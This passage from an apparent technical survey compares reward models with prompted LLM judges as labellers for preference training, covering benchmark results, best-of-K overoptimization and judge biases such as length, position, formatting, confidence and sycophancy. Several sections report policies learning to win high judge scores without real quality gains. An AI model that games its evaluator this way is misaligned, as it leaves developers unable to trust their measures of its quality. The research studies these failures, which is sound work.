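| Labels from | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
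| ArmoRM (8B) | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Simple prompted judge | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| UltraFeedback prompted judge | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 38.7 |
| Checklist prompted judge | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

(The first three benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions. The FollowBench figure is the share of constraints satisfied, and the AlpacaEval figure includes the correction for length.)

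Although ArmoRM is nine times smaller than the simple prompted judge, it was a better guide on InFoBench and AlpacaEval and about equal on the other three benchmarks. Its results against the UltraFeedback judge were mixed. The checklist judge beat ArmoRM on every benchmark except AlpacaEval, and only its labels improved the policy on all five.

The same 72-billion-parameter model produced both the best and some of the worst labels, depending on its instructions. One example shows why. When asked to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish, the policy wrote one correct answer and one that turned into fragments of several languages. The simple judge gave both 100 out of 100. With the checklist, the same model gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. The Skywork reward model also scored the correct translation well above the garbled one, but it gave two good sentences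 containing the word "dense" very different scores, 33.1 and 8.0.

The checklist judge did worse than ArmoRM on most of RewardBench, scoring 71.4 against 90.5 in Safety and 88.5 against 97.3 in Reasoning. Someone who chose a judge by its RewardBench score would have picked ArmoRM and trained a policy that was worse at following instructions. The low Safety score is still a good reason not to rely on these checklists to teach a model what to refuse, which Viswanathan and colleagues didn't design them to do.

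This experiment compared whole procedures more than the judges alone, because each judge kept a different 40% of the pairs. The checklist judge also had help from programs, which may have favoured it on IFEval, since IFEval also uses programs to check answers.

Chen and colleagues ran a later version of this test with the same policy and DPO settings, and evaluated the results on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. With labels from the 8-billion-parameter RIGHTDIFF, the generative reward model that lists the differences between two answers, the policy scored 56.4 and 42.5. With labels from RubricRM, another generative reward model, which writes a rubric for each comparison, it scored 52.9 and 41.3. Both results were better than the 50.8 and 38.1 it scored with labels from ArmoRM, which is about the same size as the other two judges. RIGHTDIFF led the larger Skywork reward model by only about one point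 on each benchmark.

Chen and colleagues' other figures exactly match those of Viswanathan and colleagues, so they are not a second test of ArmoRM or the prompted judges. Chen and colleagues also describe the simple prompted judge as GPT-4o, but the original experiment used Qwen2.5 72B, so their table is not evidence about GPT-4o as a labeller.

### A better labeller and a related evaluator

Switching to ArmoRM from an older reward model had a large effect in an experiment by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. Its implied score for an answer is the average log probability per token, and the chosen answer has to lead by a set margin. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote five answers to each prompt, and a reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. Meng and colleagues first used a reward model called PairRM, then repeated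 the experiment with ArmoRM:

| Training and labels | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Grade-school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 26.0 | 22.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO, PairRM | 40.3 | 32.6 | 49.8 |
| DPO, ArmoRM | 48.2 | 35.2 | 54.5 |
| SimPO, PairRM | 44.7 | 33.8 | 50.7 |
| SimPO, ArmoRM | 53.7 | 36.5 | 55.7 |

On AlpacaEval, changing the reward model added 8 to 9 points, while changing from DPO to SimPO added 4 to 6. Some of SimPO's gain may come from training settings that Meng and colleagues changed at the same time. Win rates like these have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance. ArmoRM's final lead over the Self-Taught Evaluator is probably too large as well.

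Mathematics got worse with either reward model. *Thinking LLMs* found a similar drop on the same mathematics test. Training on the Self-Taught Evaluator's labels, without notes, lowered accuracy from 69.7% to 51.3% when the model had to give only the final number. Only about 2% of that paper's training prompts were about mathematics. A judge's labels can't improve a skill that the prompts hardly cover, and training on other things may weaken it.

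The gains on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard call for some caution because a prompted judge, GPT-4 Turbo, scores both. ArmoRM learned most of its ratings from GPT-4, so a policy trained on ArmoRM's labels learns some of GPT-4's preferences and is then graded by a closely related model. This may give ArmoRM an advantage, unrelated to answer quality, over a judge built on Llama or Qwen. ArmoRM had also trained on GPT-4's ratings of answers to the same UltraFeedback prompts that Meng and colleagues used.

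Evidence that doesn't depend on a prompted judge is less favourable to ArmoRM, but not wholly negative. Training on ArmoRM's labels lowered the score on IFEval, a benchmark graded by programs, by 1.3 points. Chatbot Arena votes showed at most a small improvement in the Llama model that Frick and colleagues trained on ArmoRM's labels. But when Meng and colleagues used ArmoRM and SimPO to train Google's Gemma 2 9B, the model rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena and became the highest-ranked model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. People clearly preferred the trained version, so GPT-4's preferences can't explain the whole gain. No other judge labelled data for the same Gemma model, so it isn't known whether ArmoRM was the best choice.

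Developers have also trained models on GPT-4o's verdicts, as Microsoft did for Phi-4. GPT-4o labelled the Tülu 3 preference mixture too, and DPO on that mixture raised the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.3, according to Malik and colleagues. A prompted judge's labels can evidently produce a good model, but without a matching run on ArmoRM's labels, these projects don't show which judge is better.

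### Choosing among many answers

In the experiments so far, the judge labelled at most 16 answers per prompt. Overoptimization becomes a greater risk when the judge has more answers to choose from. Frick and colleagues measured this with best-of-K curves, where K is the N in best-of-N. For each question, they drew K answers that a program could check from a language model, selected the one the reward model scored highest, and recorded how often the selected answer was correct. They repeated this for every K from 1 to 32 to produce a curve.

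If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, a perfect judge picks a correct answer with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each answer independently has a 30% chance of being correct, a judge that always picks a correct answer when there is one succeeds 30% of the time with one answer and 94% of the time with eight. A judge that picks at random stays at 30% however many answers it sees.

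A judge with one blind spot has a different curve. Suppose that 2% of all answers are wrong in a way that always earns them the top score, that 30% of the others are correct, and that the judge is otherwise perfect. It picks a correct answer only if the sample has none of the deceptive answers and at least one correct one:

0.98^K × (1 − 0.7^K)

| K | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
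| Correct pick | 29% | 70% | 80% | 72% | 52% |

Having more answers to choose from helps up to about eight. Beyond that, a larger sample mainly makes a deceptive answer more likely to turn up. The judge's score for its pick rises or stays level as the sample grows, so a developer who watched only the score would see no problem. This judge would also do very well on an ordinary accuracy test, choosing correctly in 97% of random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer.

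Real reward models showed the same pattern in Frick and colleagues' experiment, where many of the curves for coding questions rose and then fell. They describe each curve by its highest point and its value at 32 answers, and a gap between the two is a sign of overoptimization. They say that choosing the best of 32 answers moves a model's output about as far from its usual behaviour as reinforcement learning with PPO does, so the curves give some indication of what might happen in training.

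Accuracy tests are still useful for choosing a reward model for best-of-N. Malik and colleagues had a Tülu 3 model write 16 answers to each question from seven benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They then used 113 reward models to pick the best ones. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The correlation was highest for the Factuality questions, and scores on the mathematics questions predicted results well in both mathematics and coding. The reward models varied widely in quality, so the high correlation doesn't mean that the benchmark can separate two models with similar scores.

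### Reinforcement learning and shared origin

Test scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tülu 3 model with PPO and measured its average score on the nine tasks. Very weak reward models gave poor results. But among those that suited the policy and scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, higher accuracy brought little further improvement. With each of these, the trained model averaged about 60.3, the score DPO had reached, and with the best one it scored slightly higher.

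GPT-4o produced those DPO labels, and many of the reward models were trained on the same labels. The experiment therefore also compares two ways to use a prompted judge. Developers can train the policy directly on the judge's verdicts, or train a reward model on the verdicts and use that model to score new answers during reinforcement learning. The two methods led to similar results in this experiment.

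The exceptions were reward models with a different origin from the policy. When a reward model started from Llama 3.1 Instruct instead of a Tülu model, the trained policy did much worse, even if the reward model was among the best on RewardBench 2. This is surprising because Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct start from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Results also suffered, though less, when the reward model and the policy were trained on different prompts. Changing the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point did not remove the gap. Scores on other benchmarks, like those on RewardBench 2, correlated well with best-of-N results but poorly with reinforcement learning results.

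Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model. That advice counts against using ArmoRM as it is for PPO, since few current policies share its Llama 3 backbone. Prompted judges nearly always have a different origin from the policy too, but the PPO runs included only reward models, so it is unclear whether prompted judges cause the same trouble.

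Shared origin seems to matter less when the judge only labels pairs for DPO. ArmoRM's labels worked well for Gemma, a different model family. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B was closely related to the policy, but its labels produced a worse model than labels from InternLM2-7B, which came from another developer.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

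Part of the reason for the weak link between accuracy and reinforcement learning is mathematical. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analysed policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO. In the simplest case, where the policy has one adjustable number for each possible answer, a training step changes that number in proportion to

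probability of the answer × (score of the answer − average score)

If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the second factor is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. Take three equally likely answers, where A is better than B and B is better than C:

| Reward model | A | B | C | Pairs in the right order | First push towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, narrow scores | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 3 of 3 | 0.003 |
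| Less accurate, wide scores | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 of 3 | 0.167 |

The second reward model gets one pair wrong, but it pushes the policy towards the best answer 50 times as strongly. Razin and colleagues prove that when a reward model's scores for the policy's initial answers vary little, both the reward model's score and the true quality improve slowly. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be less useful for training than a less accurate one.

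The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model might separate good answers from terrible ones by a wide margin but give all good answers similar scores. A weak policy would then learn from it quickly and a strong one slowly. So no single reward model is best for all policies, and a benchmark that tests reward models without the policy can't identify the best one for that policy.

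ArmoRM's scores lie close together. A developer could multiply them all by a fixed factor for reinforcement learning, but that wouldn't help with individual prompts on which the scores are unusually close. Some newer algorithms, such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sample several answers to each prompt and divide their scores by the spread, which should remove much of this disadvantage but also magnifies small differences that may be only noise. DPO avoids the issue because it uses only the order of the answers.

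### When the judge's score rises and quality falls

A wide spread of scores helps only if better answers score higher. Even then, training may change the policy's answers so much that they no longer resemble those the judge learned to assess. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage in online DPO, where the policy writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them. The study used four policies with up to 7 billion parameters. The judges included a small, older reward model called DeBERTa, the newer Skywork-Reward-V2, a safety reward model called Beaver, and prompted GPT-5 models. The study compared each trained policy with its starting point by its win rate according to the judge and by its accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

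When the goal was to make the policy harmless, policies trained with DeBERTa often won more than 90% of the comparisons that DeBERTa judged. In some of these runs, benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Skywork and Beaver generally produced smaller gains and less damage. For the Qwen3 1.7B policy, win rates with Skywork were around 50% to 60%. These figures show that a very high win rate from a weak judge can be a warning sign, but they can't show which judge was best, because each judge scored the policy it helped to train.

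The damage also varied widely between runs. Gemma 2B lost an average of 12.4 points on the benchmarks with DeBERTa and 9.6 with Beaver, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points. Some runs collapsed while others were almost unharmed, so one successful run is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

Prompted judges can fail in similar ways. In early experiments with checklists, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the model being trained sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They gave every checklist an extra requirement, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and suit its context.

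Judges that reason before scoring can delay the problem without solving it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2, studied this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. In an artificial setting, they treated the scores of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce them. Some of these judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately, much as a reward model does, while others reasoned first. After training, the two types agreed with gpt-oss-120b about equally well on a fixed test.

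Liu and colleagues saw the difference when they used the judges for up to 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning. With judges that scored immediately, even one with 14 billion parameters, the policy's score from the judge used in training kept rising while its score from gpt-oss-120b began to fall, as in the best-of-K curves. With a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters, the policy's score from gpt-oss-120b also became very high, and longer reasoning improved the results further. Giving the other judges rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b did not close the gap, so the benefit came from more than having explicit criteria. The reasoning judges had to learn from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, because training them only to match its scores was not enough.

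When the researchers read the outputs, however, they found that the policies had learned to get high marks from gpt-oss-120b without a matching improvement in quality, even though the team's prompt already included a rule to guard against such outputs. The same behaviour also earned high marks from GPT-4.1, the default judge in a newer version of Arena-Hard. There, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models. A strong prompted judge was therefore unreliable both for training the model and for independently checking the result.

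The best AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard results for ArmoRM and the checklist judge also rely on scores from prompted evaluators. Those results are probably less distorted, because one or a few rounds of DPO on sampled answers usually optimize a model less strongly against a judge than 1,200 steps of reinforcement learning do. Confirming them would still require human votes or programs that check the answers.

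## What does each judge reward for the wrong reasons?

Both kinds of judge reward things that don't make an answer better, such as length, neat formatting or a confident tone. The order of two answers can sway a prompted judge that compares them, but it can't affect ArmoRM, which scores each answer separately. In one test on human votes, ArmoRM also favoured long answers less than most prompted judges did. For most other biases, the quality of a judge's training matters more than its type. The best reward models and the best prompted judges are about equally hard to mislead, and weak judges of either kind are easy to mislead.

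A judge is biased if its verdict changes when somebody adds headings or a flattering remark to an answer without changing its quality. This differs from an ordinary error, in which the judge misjudges the quality itself. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36.

### Length

Part of Frick and colleagues' benchmark of Chatbot Arena votes covers the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. A judge that rewards length for its own sake should do badly on these pairs. But a judge that always picked the shorter answer would get nearly all of them right, so the result is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's accuracy on the other pairs.

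That accuracy can be estimated. The rule "always pick the longer answer" agrees with about 60% of all votes, so the shorter answer won about 40% of the time, and

overall accuracy ≈ 0.4 × accuracy when the shorter answer won + 0.6 × accuracy when the longer answer won

ArmoRM was right on 56.8% of the pairs where the shorter answer won and on 60.6% of all pairs. It must therefore have been right on about 63% of the rest. The prompted judges in this table used the Arena-Hard instructions:

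| Judge | Shorter answer won | Longer answer won (estimate) | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (reward model) | 62.7% | 57% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (prompted) | 59.9% | 70% | 65.7% |
| ArmoRM (reward model) | 56.8% | 63% | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o (prompted) | 52.7% | 78% | 67.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (prompted) | 45.3% | 77% | 64.3% |
| Starling-RM-34B (reward model) | 39.2% | 79% | 62.9% |

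(The estimates are rough. The length rule itself gets 6% of the first group right instead of none, perhaps because of ties or a different way of measuring length.)

ArmoRM's accuracy differs by about 6 points between the two groups, compared with 25 for GPT-4o and 32 for Llama. On these estimates, ArmoRM picks the longer answer slightly less often than the voters do (about 55% of the time, compared with 60%), and GPT-4o picks it slightly more often (about 65%).

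Nemotron and ArmoRM, the two reward models that did best on the shorter-answer pairs, both predict verbosity as a separate rating. ArmoRM's result is what its verbosity penalty is meant to produce, but Frick and colleagues didn't test ArmoRM without the penalty, so its backbone or its training pairs may explain the result instead. ArmoRM's smaller length bias didn't make it the better judge overall.

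Reward models differ more on the shorter-answer pairs than prompted judges do. Starling-RM-34B agreed with more voters overall than ArmoRM did, but it got only 39% of these pairs right.

Instructions can reduce a prompted judge's length bias, but not reliably. The Arena-Hard prompt includes an instruction to consider whether an answer is concise. With that prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged 52.3% of the pairs in which the shorter answer was better, compared with 45.4% with the AlpacaEval prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o improved by about 3 percentage points, and Llama didn't improve.

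Even a judge that has been told to value conciseness may largely ignore it. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked prompted judges for an overall verdict and for separate verdicts on five qualities. Across the models being judged, the overall score correlated at 0.96 with completeness but only 0.11 with conciseness. They then altered one model's answers and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Compressing every answer as far as possible while keeping its factual claims lowered the model's score by 63%, whereas making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered it by only 13%.

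### Correcting the score for length

Better training data can reduce a reward model's length bias, but it can also overcorrect it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each question, a Llama model wrote a correct answer of about 171 words and a wrong one of about 184, then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words. A judge that rewards only correctness should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

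None of the five models was equally accurate with short and long correct answers. DeBERTa, the oldest, chose the correct answer at a high rate when it was long, but only at chance when it was short. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove length bias, had the opposite bias and erred more often when the correct answer was long and the wrong one was short.

Fein and colleagues' correction changes the score and needs no retraining. They average the reward model's internal representations of the long correct answers, subtract the average for the short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. For any new answer with representation h, they remove the part that lies along p before computing the score:

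corrected h = h − (p · h) p

Removing the direction works whether a reward model mistakenly rewards length or punishes it. When Fein and colleagues had the reward models choose the best of 64 answers to new mathematics questions, the correction raised average accuracy slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. It lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

ArmoRM's penalty works on average over a whole dataset, so it can leave a bias among the answers to a single prompt, which a judge has to compare. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found this problem with another published correction, which adjusts scores using a curve fitted to length. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four modern reward models ended up favouring shorter answers on AlpacaEval,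 and three had a stronger length bias than before the correction. ArmoRM was not part of this test, but its penalty relies on the same kind of average.

Removing one bias may also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge and a penalty for length:

reward = judge's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

The experiment compared length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. As the penalty rose, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the confidence the model expressed in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy,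 so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization moving from one weakness of the judge to another. Hedging takes words, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher, so a model under pressure to be brief drops its hedges first. This is plausible, but it may not explain the whole loss of accuracy, because a model that has to write less may also leave out reasoning that would have led it to the right answer.

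The finding is more a warning about ArmoRM's penalty than evidence against it. The penalty is an example of a general correction that Lamparth and colleagues describe, in which a developer subtracts a multiple of one measured feature from the score. They prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether such a correction removed the bias or moved it to another feature. The outcome also depends on the model being trained. To find out, a developer has to train a model against the corrected judge, or at least use the judge to pick the best of N answers, and then measure confidence and flattery as well as length. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough to rule out such a shift.

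### Position

ArmoRM scores each answer separately, so swapping two answers can't change its verdict. A prompted judge that compares answers reads them as one text and processes the second in the context of the first, so their order can affect its verdict. Generative reward models that compare pairs are open to the same problem, but prompted judges that rate each answer separately avoid it.

The order of the answers can have a large effect on the verdict. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which GPT-4o kept its verdict 77.6% of the time after two answers were swapped, and Claude 3.5 did so 83.2% of the time. Both rates fell below 50% when the models judged three or four answers at once. Some of these changes are probably random, since Yorke found that GPT-4.1 changed many verdicts even when the prompt stayed the same.

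Zhou and colleagues measured bias towards the first answer more directly. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the better answer 83% of the time when that answer came first, but swapping the order made more than half of those correct verdicts wrong. The swap affected stronger judges much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 9.6% of its correct verdicts and DeepSeek-R1 lost 7.9%.

Position bias is the easiest bias to correct in a prompted judge. Asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped the second time, cancels a consistent preference for one position.

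Reward models can still be affected by the order of options within a single text. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct option between positions A and D. All five favoured some positions, with differences of 2 to 28% depending on the model. This suggests that a reward model may misjudge answers to multiple-choice questions, or answers that list several options, though ArmoRM's verdict still doesn't depend on which of two answers a developer scores first.

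### Twelve biases in one test

Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, is useful here because it tests 11 prompted and generative judges and 7 reward models in the same way. The researchers started from pairs that people had already ranked. For biases of style, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrite both answers, so that the worse answer gained a feature such as attractive formatting and the better answer lost it. They then measured how many correct verdicts this overturned:

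bias sensitivity = verdicts that were right before and wrong after / all verdicts that were right before

The table shows this percentage for five judges. The bottom row averages the nine biases that apply to every judge, weighting each by its number of test pairs.

| Bias towards | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (prompted) | Qwen3 8B (prompted) | Prometheus 7B (generative reward model) | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | Malik and colleagues' 8B reward model |
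|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.2 | 41.2 | 51.2 | 12.5 | 38.2 |
| Citing authorities | 3.1 | 12.9 | 62.5 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| Attractive formatting | 22.1 | 22.4 | 53.2 | 22.2 | 35.2 |
| Confident tone | 5.9 | 17.7 | 68.4 | 7.0 | 20.7 |
| Flattery and agreement | 8.1 | 26.9 | 45.4 | 10.5 | 19.8 |
| Emotional tone | 5.5 | 10.6 | 51.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Specific-sounding detail | 1.7 | 12.5 | 68.6 | 7.8 | 18.9 |
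| Gender cues | 10.3 | 21.7 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 32.5 |
| Race cues | 12.7 | 29.5 | 30.1 | 18.0 | 39.3 |
| Majority opinion | 19.5 | 21.7 | 25.2 | – | – |
| Apparent second thoughts | 11.9 | 7.1 | 15.2 | – | – |
| Position | 9.6 | 45.8 | 30.8 | – | – |
| Average of the first nine | 8.5 | 20.8 | 51.8 | 11.4 | 23.3 |

The last three biases depend on text around the answers, so they don't apply to a reward model that scores one answer at a time. For "majority opinion", the researchers told the judge that most people preferred the worse answer. For "apparent second thoughts", they inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers, which makes the second look like a correction of the first.

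The two Qwen3 judges give the fairest comparison because they start from the same 8-billion-parameter model. That model lost 20.8% of its correct verdicts as a prompted judge, and 11.4% after Liu and colleagues had trained it as a reward model on millions of filtered preference pairs. Most of the improvement was in length, flattery, confidence and race, while formatting misled both versions equally.

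However, training a model to judge does not guarantee that it will resist these biases. Prometheus was also trained to judge, and it was the most easily misled of all 18 judges. Malik and colleagues' reward model and the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 could not be told apart by their accuracy on the unaltered pairs, which was about 83% for both, but Malik and colleagues' model lost twice as many correct verdicts when the biases were added.

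The percentages in this table count only verdicts that went from right to wrong, but rewriting an answer also turns some wrong verdicts into right ones. Across all twelve biases, Claude lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, while GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained only 118. A rate near 10% may therefore mostly reflect close decisions that could go either way, while a rate near 40% shows that the bias sways the judge.

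The benchmark may also make strong prompted judges look better than they are. After rewriting the answers, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs on which Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the human ranking. This removed pairs where the rewriting had changed the quality of an answer, but it would also have removed pairs where the bias led Gemini to choose the wrong answer. Other prompted judges may get the same pairs wrong.

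Zhou and colleagues propose correcting these biases by adding rejected answers with the misleading feature to the training data, so that the judge learns not to reward it. They report that this makes both kinds of judge less biased and largely preserves their accuracy.

### Formatting and confidence

Formatting is the most persistent of the style biases in JudgeBiasBench. It overturned at least 12% of correct verdicts for every judge tested and 20% to 50% for the reward models. GRM-Llama3-8B had the highest rate among the reward models, at 50.2%. It was also the only one of them built on Llama 3, the model ArmoRM is built on.

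The benchmark did not include ArmoRM. The only direct measurements of it come from *reward-lens*, which scored pairs of answers that differed in one feature. ArmoRM's average score difference, in standard deviations, was +0.91 for formatting (two pairs), +2.40 for confidence (two pairs) and −0.02 for length (three pairs). Positive numbers mean the model rewards the feature.

These numbers fit the idea that suppressing a preference for length leaves a preference for confidence, but two or three pairs are too few to establish anything. In the same probes, an older Skywork reward model seemed to penalise formatting, at −0.95, again from two pairs. But in JudgeBiasBench, which has 304 pairs for this bias, attractive formatting overturned 46.8% of that same model's correct verdicts, so the small probe apparently got the direction wrong.

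Fein and colleagues' evidence on confidence is much stronger. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and left others direct. If a reward model can tell right from wrong, its scores should run in this order:

correct and direct ≥ correct and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

A wrong answer should score higher if it admits doubt, because the admission warns the reader. All five reward models instead preferred wrong answers stated without doubt. Hedging the correct answer also reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training a policy on such scores would reward it for sounding sure whether or not it is right.

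Removing an "uncertainty" direction from the representation, by the same method as for length, reduced this bias in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models preferred direct answers on questions they could answer and hedged answers on questions they got wrong.

A related correction had mixed results. Fein and colleagues attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each correct answer and checked which label the reward model scored highest. They then measured how strongly this choice correlated with whether the model could answer the question. For the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama version, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, and a half-strength correction left it unchanged. A setting that works for one reward model may not suit another.

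Asking a prompted judge to score each quality separately may help less than it seems to. When Feuer and colleagues asked for separate scores on style, correctness and safety, the style score had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. The judge's general impression may have shaped its style score, so the correlation doesn't prove that style decided the verdict. But rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, without changing any facts, lowered the model's score by 96%, far more than the factual errors did.

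### Agreement with the user

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues first found questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggestion from the user, such as a wrong answer, and checked whether the model now scored the suggested answer highest. Ideally, the model would agree with the user 0% of the time when the user is wrong and 100% of the time when the user is right.

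| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Malik and colleagues' model (8B) | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 0.6B) | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama, 8B) | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3, 8B) | 24% | 96% |

The models all scored the correct answer highest without the suggestion, so not knowing the answer can't explain the first column. But the result depends on the test for flattery. Malik and colleagues' model agreed with a mistaken user 58% of the time in this test, but lost only 19.8% of its correct verdicts in JudgeBiasBench, which made the answers more flattering and left the user's message unchanged.

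Changing the score didn't solve this problem. When Fein and colleagues removed a direction for agreement, the models agreed less with users who were wrong, but also with those who were right. A single direction in the representation apparently doesn't separate flattery from justified agreement. A gate like ArmoRM's sets its weights from the prompt, so the weights could in principle change when a user states an opinion. In *reward-lens*, ArmoRM strongly penalised flattery, but that result also comes from only two pairs.

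Prompted judges have the same weakness. *Chain-of-Models* asked nine language models to choose between two answers after the user had said which one they preferred. Their accuracy ranged from 24% to 58.5%, with GPT-4o scoring highest. The paper then had a second model review the first one's reasoning before giving the final verdict. With GPT-4o reviewing Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy rose from 25.5% to 53%. GPT-4o still scored higher when it judged alone, so a developer who can use it would do better to replace the first judge than to audit it.

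The best reviewer also varied with the bias. On factual questions, GPT-4o was the best reviewer when the prompt claimed that most people or leading experts favoured a wrong option. When the user favoured the wrong option, GPT-4o's review lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 64%, while GLM-5's review raised it to 89%. The simplest precaution against a judge siding with the user is to remove the user's opinion from the judge's prompt where the task allows it.

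### Gender and race

To test for these biases, Zhou and colleagues put a sentence such as "I am a woman" or "I am black" in front of the better answer. The seven reward models lost between 15% and 55% of their correct verdicts. The general prompted judges lost between 9% and 30%, and the strongest, such as Claude and DeepSeek-R1, lost less than 14%.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that reward models have absorbed discriminatory associations, but their test is weaker evidence for this than the numbers make it appear. A chatbot that opens an answer about decimals with "I am black" has written something irrelevant and untrue, and a judge could reasonably mark it down for that. Comparing it with an equally irrelevant sentence, such as "I am a teacher", would show how much of the effect comes from identity. The difference between the two kinds of judge still matters, because a policy trained on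 such scores might learn to treat people differently. The natural correction is to train on pairs in which identity varies but quality doesn't.

### Favouring related models

Prompted judges tend to prefer their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) showed this with news summaries, without relying on human ratings. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. If both judged only on quality, the two figures should add up to 100%, since only one summary can be better. In the study, they added up to more than 100% for each pair of judges. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 also favoured their own summaries when they scored each summary separately, so pointwise judging doesn't remove this bias.

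A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) allows for this by comparing each judge's verdicts with a trusted reference verdict. It tested two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and an ordinary chat model, all built on Qwen2.5 32B. Like ordinary models, the reasoning models rated their own answers too highly, sometimes by at least as much. The paper identifies the style of the answers and the judge's later training data as two factors that can reduce the bias. A developer could therefore have another model rewrite all the answers in one style before they are judged.

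Malik and colleagues found that reward models rank answers from the language model they are built on slightly higher on average. Fein and colleagues tested more broadly whether a reward model's scores depend on how much an answer reads like a particular language model's writing. They measured this resemblance by comparing the answer's probability under that language model with its typical probability under nine others. The correlation between resemblance and score averaged only about 0.1 in either direction, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for particular pairs of reward model and language model. In those pairs, style would account for 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of scores. Fein and colleagues class this bias, like sycophancy, among those that a simple correction to the score can't remove, because style is hard to separate from content.

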